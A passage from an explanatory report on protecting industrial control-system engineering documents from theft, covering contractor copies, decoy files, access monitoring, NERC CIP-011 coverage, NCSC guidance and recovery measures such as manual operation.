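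None of this protects the copies that contractors hold, and Dragonfly often broke into suppliers first. The NCSC recommends enforceable contract terms on confidentiality. A contract can also require the contractor to delete files when a job ends, but the owner can rarely verify the deletion, and the contractor may need the files for later repairs. Sending contractors only the files they need is more dependable, since a firm replacing one pump, for example, doesn't need drawings of the whole site.

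The file format also affects how much a thief can learn. In Fu and Gabriel's test, an AI model misread much of a long printout of control logic, while ordinary software read the original export exactly. An owner who sends out the printout and keeps the export on site therefore reveals less to a thief who relies on AI. This advantage will probably shrink as models improve, and a patient engineer can still read the printout. Even so, the export deserves stricter protection than the drawings, although it looks like an ordinary spreadsheet.

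Companies also publish some of this material. DHS and the FBI warned that information on a company's website can be operationally sensitive even if it looks innocuous. Their example is the staff-page photograph that Dragonfly downloaded, which shows that a company has to crop or shrink the image file itself, not just the version displayed on the page.

Tenders need more thought because bidders can't price a job without some detail. A public notice could describe the work in words, and the owner could send drawings only to shortlisted bidders who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Removing an old tender from a website is still worthwhile, although someone may already have a copy.

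### Decoys and bulk copying

A decoy document is a convincing fake that no employee has a reason to open, so any access to it should raise an alarm. The best evidence for decoys comes from the pipeline company whose intruders quickly copied its fake SCADA documents. This case shows that thieves will copy decoys, at least if they are looking for control-system files, but not how quickly staff would notice a theft on a busy server or how well a single fake works among thousands of real drawings.

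The alarm has to respond to copying as well as opening, because an intruder who plans to have AI sort the files has little reason to read them on the victim's network and may take the whole folder. The fake also mustn't mislead the owner's staff, since a technician who trusted a false wiring diagram could get hurt. A drawing of a pumping station that doesn't exist would be safer than an altered drawing of a real one.

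Owners can also watch for people who open or copy an unusual number of files. The main problem is false alarms. Suppose 300 people each use a drawing store 250 days a year (these numbers are invented). If the software wrongly flags each user on an average of one day in 1,000, it raises 75 false alarms a year, which one person could check. If it wrongly flags them on one day in 100, it raises 750, and staff will probably start to ignore them.

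A thief could stay below the threshold by copying a few files a day, or use the account of a records clerk who opens hundreds. Dragonfly and Volt Typhoon also deleted logs, so file-access logs should go to a separate system that an intruder on the file server can't alter.

### What the rules cover

North American electricity companies are required to protect some of this information. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. One standard, CIP-011, requires a documented program for protecting information about the grid's important computer systems. *CIP-011-3 R1* (Mejia, 2026), a presentation from the body that oversees compliance in Texas, lists these programs among the areas of focus for 2026.

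The standard covers information that someone could use to gain unauthorized access to one of these systems or threaten its security. NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) gives security procedures, collections of network addresses and network layouts as examples. A single item that is harmless by itself, such as a device's name, isn't covered.

The list of examples isn't exhaustive, so a wiring diagram for a control cabinet could well qualify. A P&ID is a harder case because it describes pipes and vessels, not the computer system, so a company could reasonably conclude that the standard doesn't apply to it. Yet a P&ID shows an attacker what he could do to the process better than any network diagram does.

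The next version, NERC's *CIP-011-4*, is unlikely to settle this. It still aims to prevent unauthorized access to the same class of information. The 2024 draft of the revised definition adds hardware that runs several virtual computers, but doesn't name process drawings or operator screens. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised security standards and 18 revised definitions in March 2026. They take effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

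CIP-011 also leaves out the grid systems that NERC rates as low impact. FERC (2026) approved a separate standard that adds checks on remote users of these systems, because attackers could do serious harm by striking many small sites together. The checks make the systems harder to break into, but they don't protect the drawings. These standards don't cover water utilities or food producers.

The NCSC's guide is for any organization that runs OT, and it covers far more kinds of information, including design documents, business information such as supplier contracts, login data, live readings and alerts, and risk assessments. Almost everything taken in the known thefts would fall into one of these groups. But the NCSC describes its principles as "goals rather than minimum requirements", so companies don't have to follow them.

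### The record that engineers and thieves both want

The NCSC's main aim in the guide is for each company to build a "definitive record" of its control systems, rather than to keep information secret. The record should be accurate, continually updated, and drawn from design documents, project files, network monitoring and the memories of staff. Engineers should check the material for completeness, accuracy and consistency, and find out how old each document is.

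Stolen files tend to have these same shortcomings, and a company that follows the guide will have corrected many of them. A thief who took the finished record would not have to synthesize the documents.

The NCSC calls the record "a high-value target". It also warns about aggregation, in which an attacker gains new capabilities by combining documents that reveal little separately. It argues that an attack is more likely to succeed when the system is easier to understand, though this matters less to an attacker who only wants crude disruption.

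The owner needs the record for the same reasons. The FBI and its partner agencies recommend comparing a controller's running program with a known good copy after an attack. Without a trustworthy copy, an engineer may not be able to tell whether someone has disabled a shutdown. The agencies also advise checking that a backup is free of malicious logic before restoring it, which is much easier if the company has tracked every change.

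AI assistants add to the conflict because they work best with linked records. Fu and Gabriel's graph of one power plant joins all seven controllers, including the safety controller, through more than 400,000 connections. Anyone who copied the database would have all of those connections.

Fu and Gabriel's assistant is harder to misuse than the database. It can't change anything in the control system, and it returns at most 150 items when it traces a signal. The graph has about 221,000 items, so someone with only a stolen login would need nearly 1,500 questions to extract them all, which should stand out in a log. Fu and Gabriel chose the limit to keep searches manageable, but other designers could also use it to hinder thieves.

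It makes more sense to keep accurate records and avoid storing them all together than to let them go out of date to confuse a thief. The company's own engineers would run into the errors in outdated records every week, while a thief might never come, or might learn what he needs from the live equipment. Passwords and remote-access settings don't belong beside the drawings, and few people need both the drawings and the hazard studies. The table that links each tag to its physical part could also have its own, shorter list of readers.

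The NCSC points out that responders need a copy of the engineering documents they can reach when the network is down. An offline copy in a locked cabinet meets that need, and an intruder can't steal it over the internet.

### When the drawings are already gone

A company can't replace its pumps and pipes as easily as it changes a stolen password, so the NCSC expects exposed OT information to stay useful to attackers for longer than information about office systems. After a theft, the owner should assume that the thief will always have the drawings and focus on measures that work even against someone who has read them. Better AI won't weaken those measures, though it could soon undo the protection that comes from messy files.

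**Remote access** comes first, because it is the easiest part of the loss to reverse. The company can replace passwords, saved connection profiles and the keys that identify its devices, and have its contractors do the same. It should remove the intruder before it finishes replacing them, or the intruder may collect the new ones. Contracts can make access harder to restrict. The NCSC gives the example of a supplier that demands round-the-clock access, which prevents the owner from opening the connection only when there is work to do. It recommends removing such terms where possible and otherwise restricting the supplier to specific equipment.

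**Separated networks** can keep a thief who has stolen engineering documents from reaching the equipment they describe. A company can divide its control network into zones, or install hardware that lets data out but not in. The NCSC cautions that a capable attacker may look for another route. It also recommends planning how to cut off the control network during an incident, including what will stop working and how to reconnect it. Some companies have a legal duty to keep supplying data to others, so they can't cut every link.

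Some controllers have a physical switch, which the FBI and its partners advise leaving in the "run" position so that nobody can change the program remotely. This would matter most to an owner whose project files an intruder has already copied. Staff should check the program before turning the switch, or they could lock in the attacker's version. The agencies describe the switch as preventing changes, so owners shouldn't count on it to prevent copying.

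**Independent safety systems** could still stop a process after an attacker disables the shutdown and alarm logic in other controllers, as the Iranian-affiliated group did in those it reached. This works only if the attacker can't reach the safety controllers too. The NCSC says designers typically give safety controllers minimal connections to other equipment. Triton's developers reached safety controllers anyway, so an owner should check the actual wiring and not rely on the design drawing.

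**Mechanical safeguards** don't depend on any program, so they still work after a thief has read about them. Physical design has limited the harm in past incidents, as the water tower did in Minnesota. But a relief valve won't stop an attacker who wastes the product by keeping the pressure just below the point where the valve opens.

Spare parts are a less obvious safeguard. The NCSC warns that attackers with deep knowledge can choose equipment that is hard to replace, to prolong the disruption. An owner whose drawings have been stolen could check them for such equipment and buy spares for whatever would be hardest to replace.

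**Manual operation** has some of the best support from real incidents. The Minot water plant's 16 hours of running manually and the repairs at the Ukrainian substations show that it can work for water and electricity distribution, but a fast chemical process may leave people too little time to react.

Staff need gauges that don't get their readings from the affected controllers, because attackers have falsified operator screens. They also need to practice working without the screens. A utility could disconnect the screens at one site during a quiet shift, with engineers standing by, and record how long the crew takes to get the process under control and how many people it needs. The drill could reveal a problem that no guide would include, such as a crew taking 40 minutes when the tank overflows in 30.
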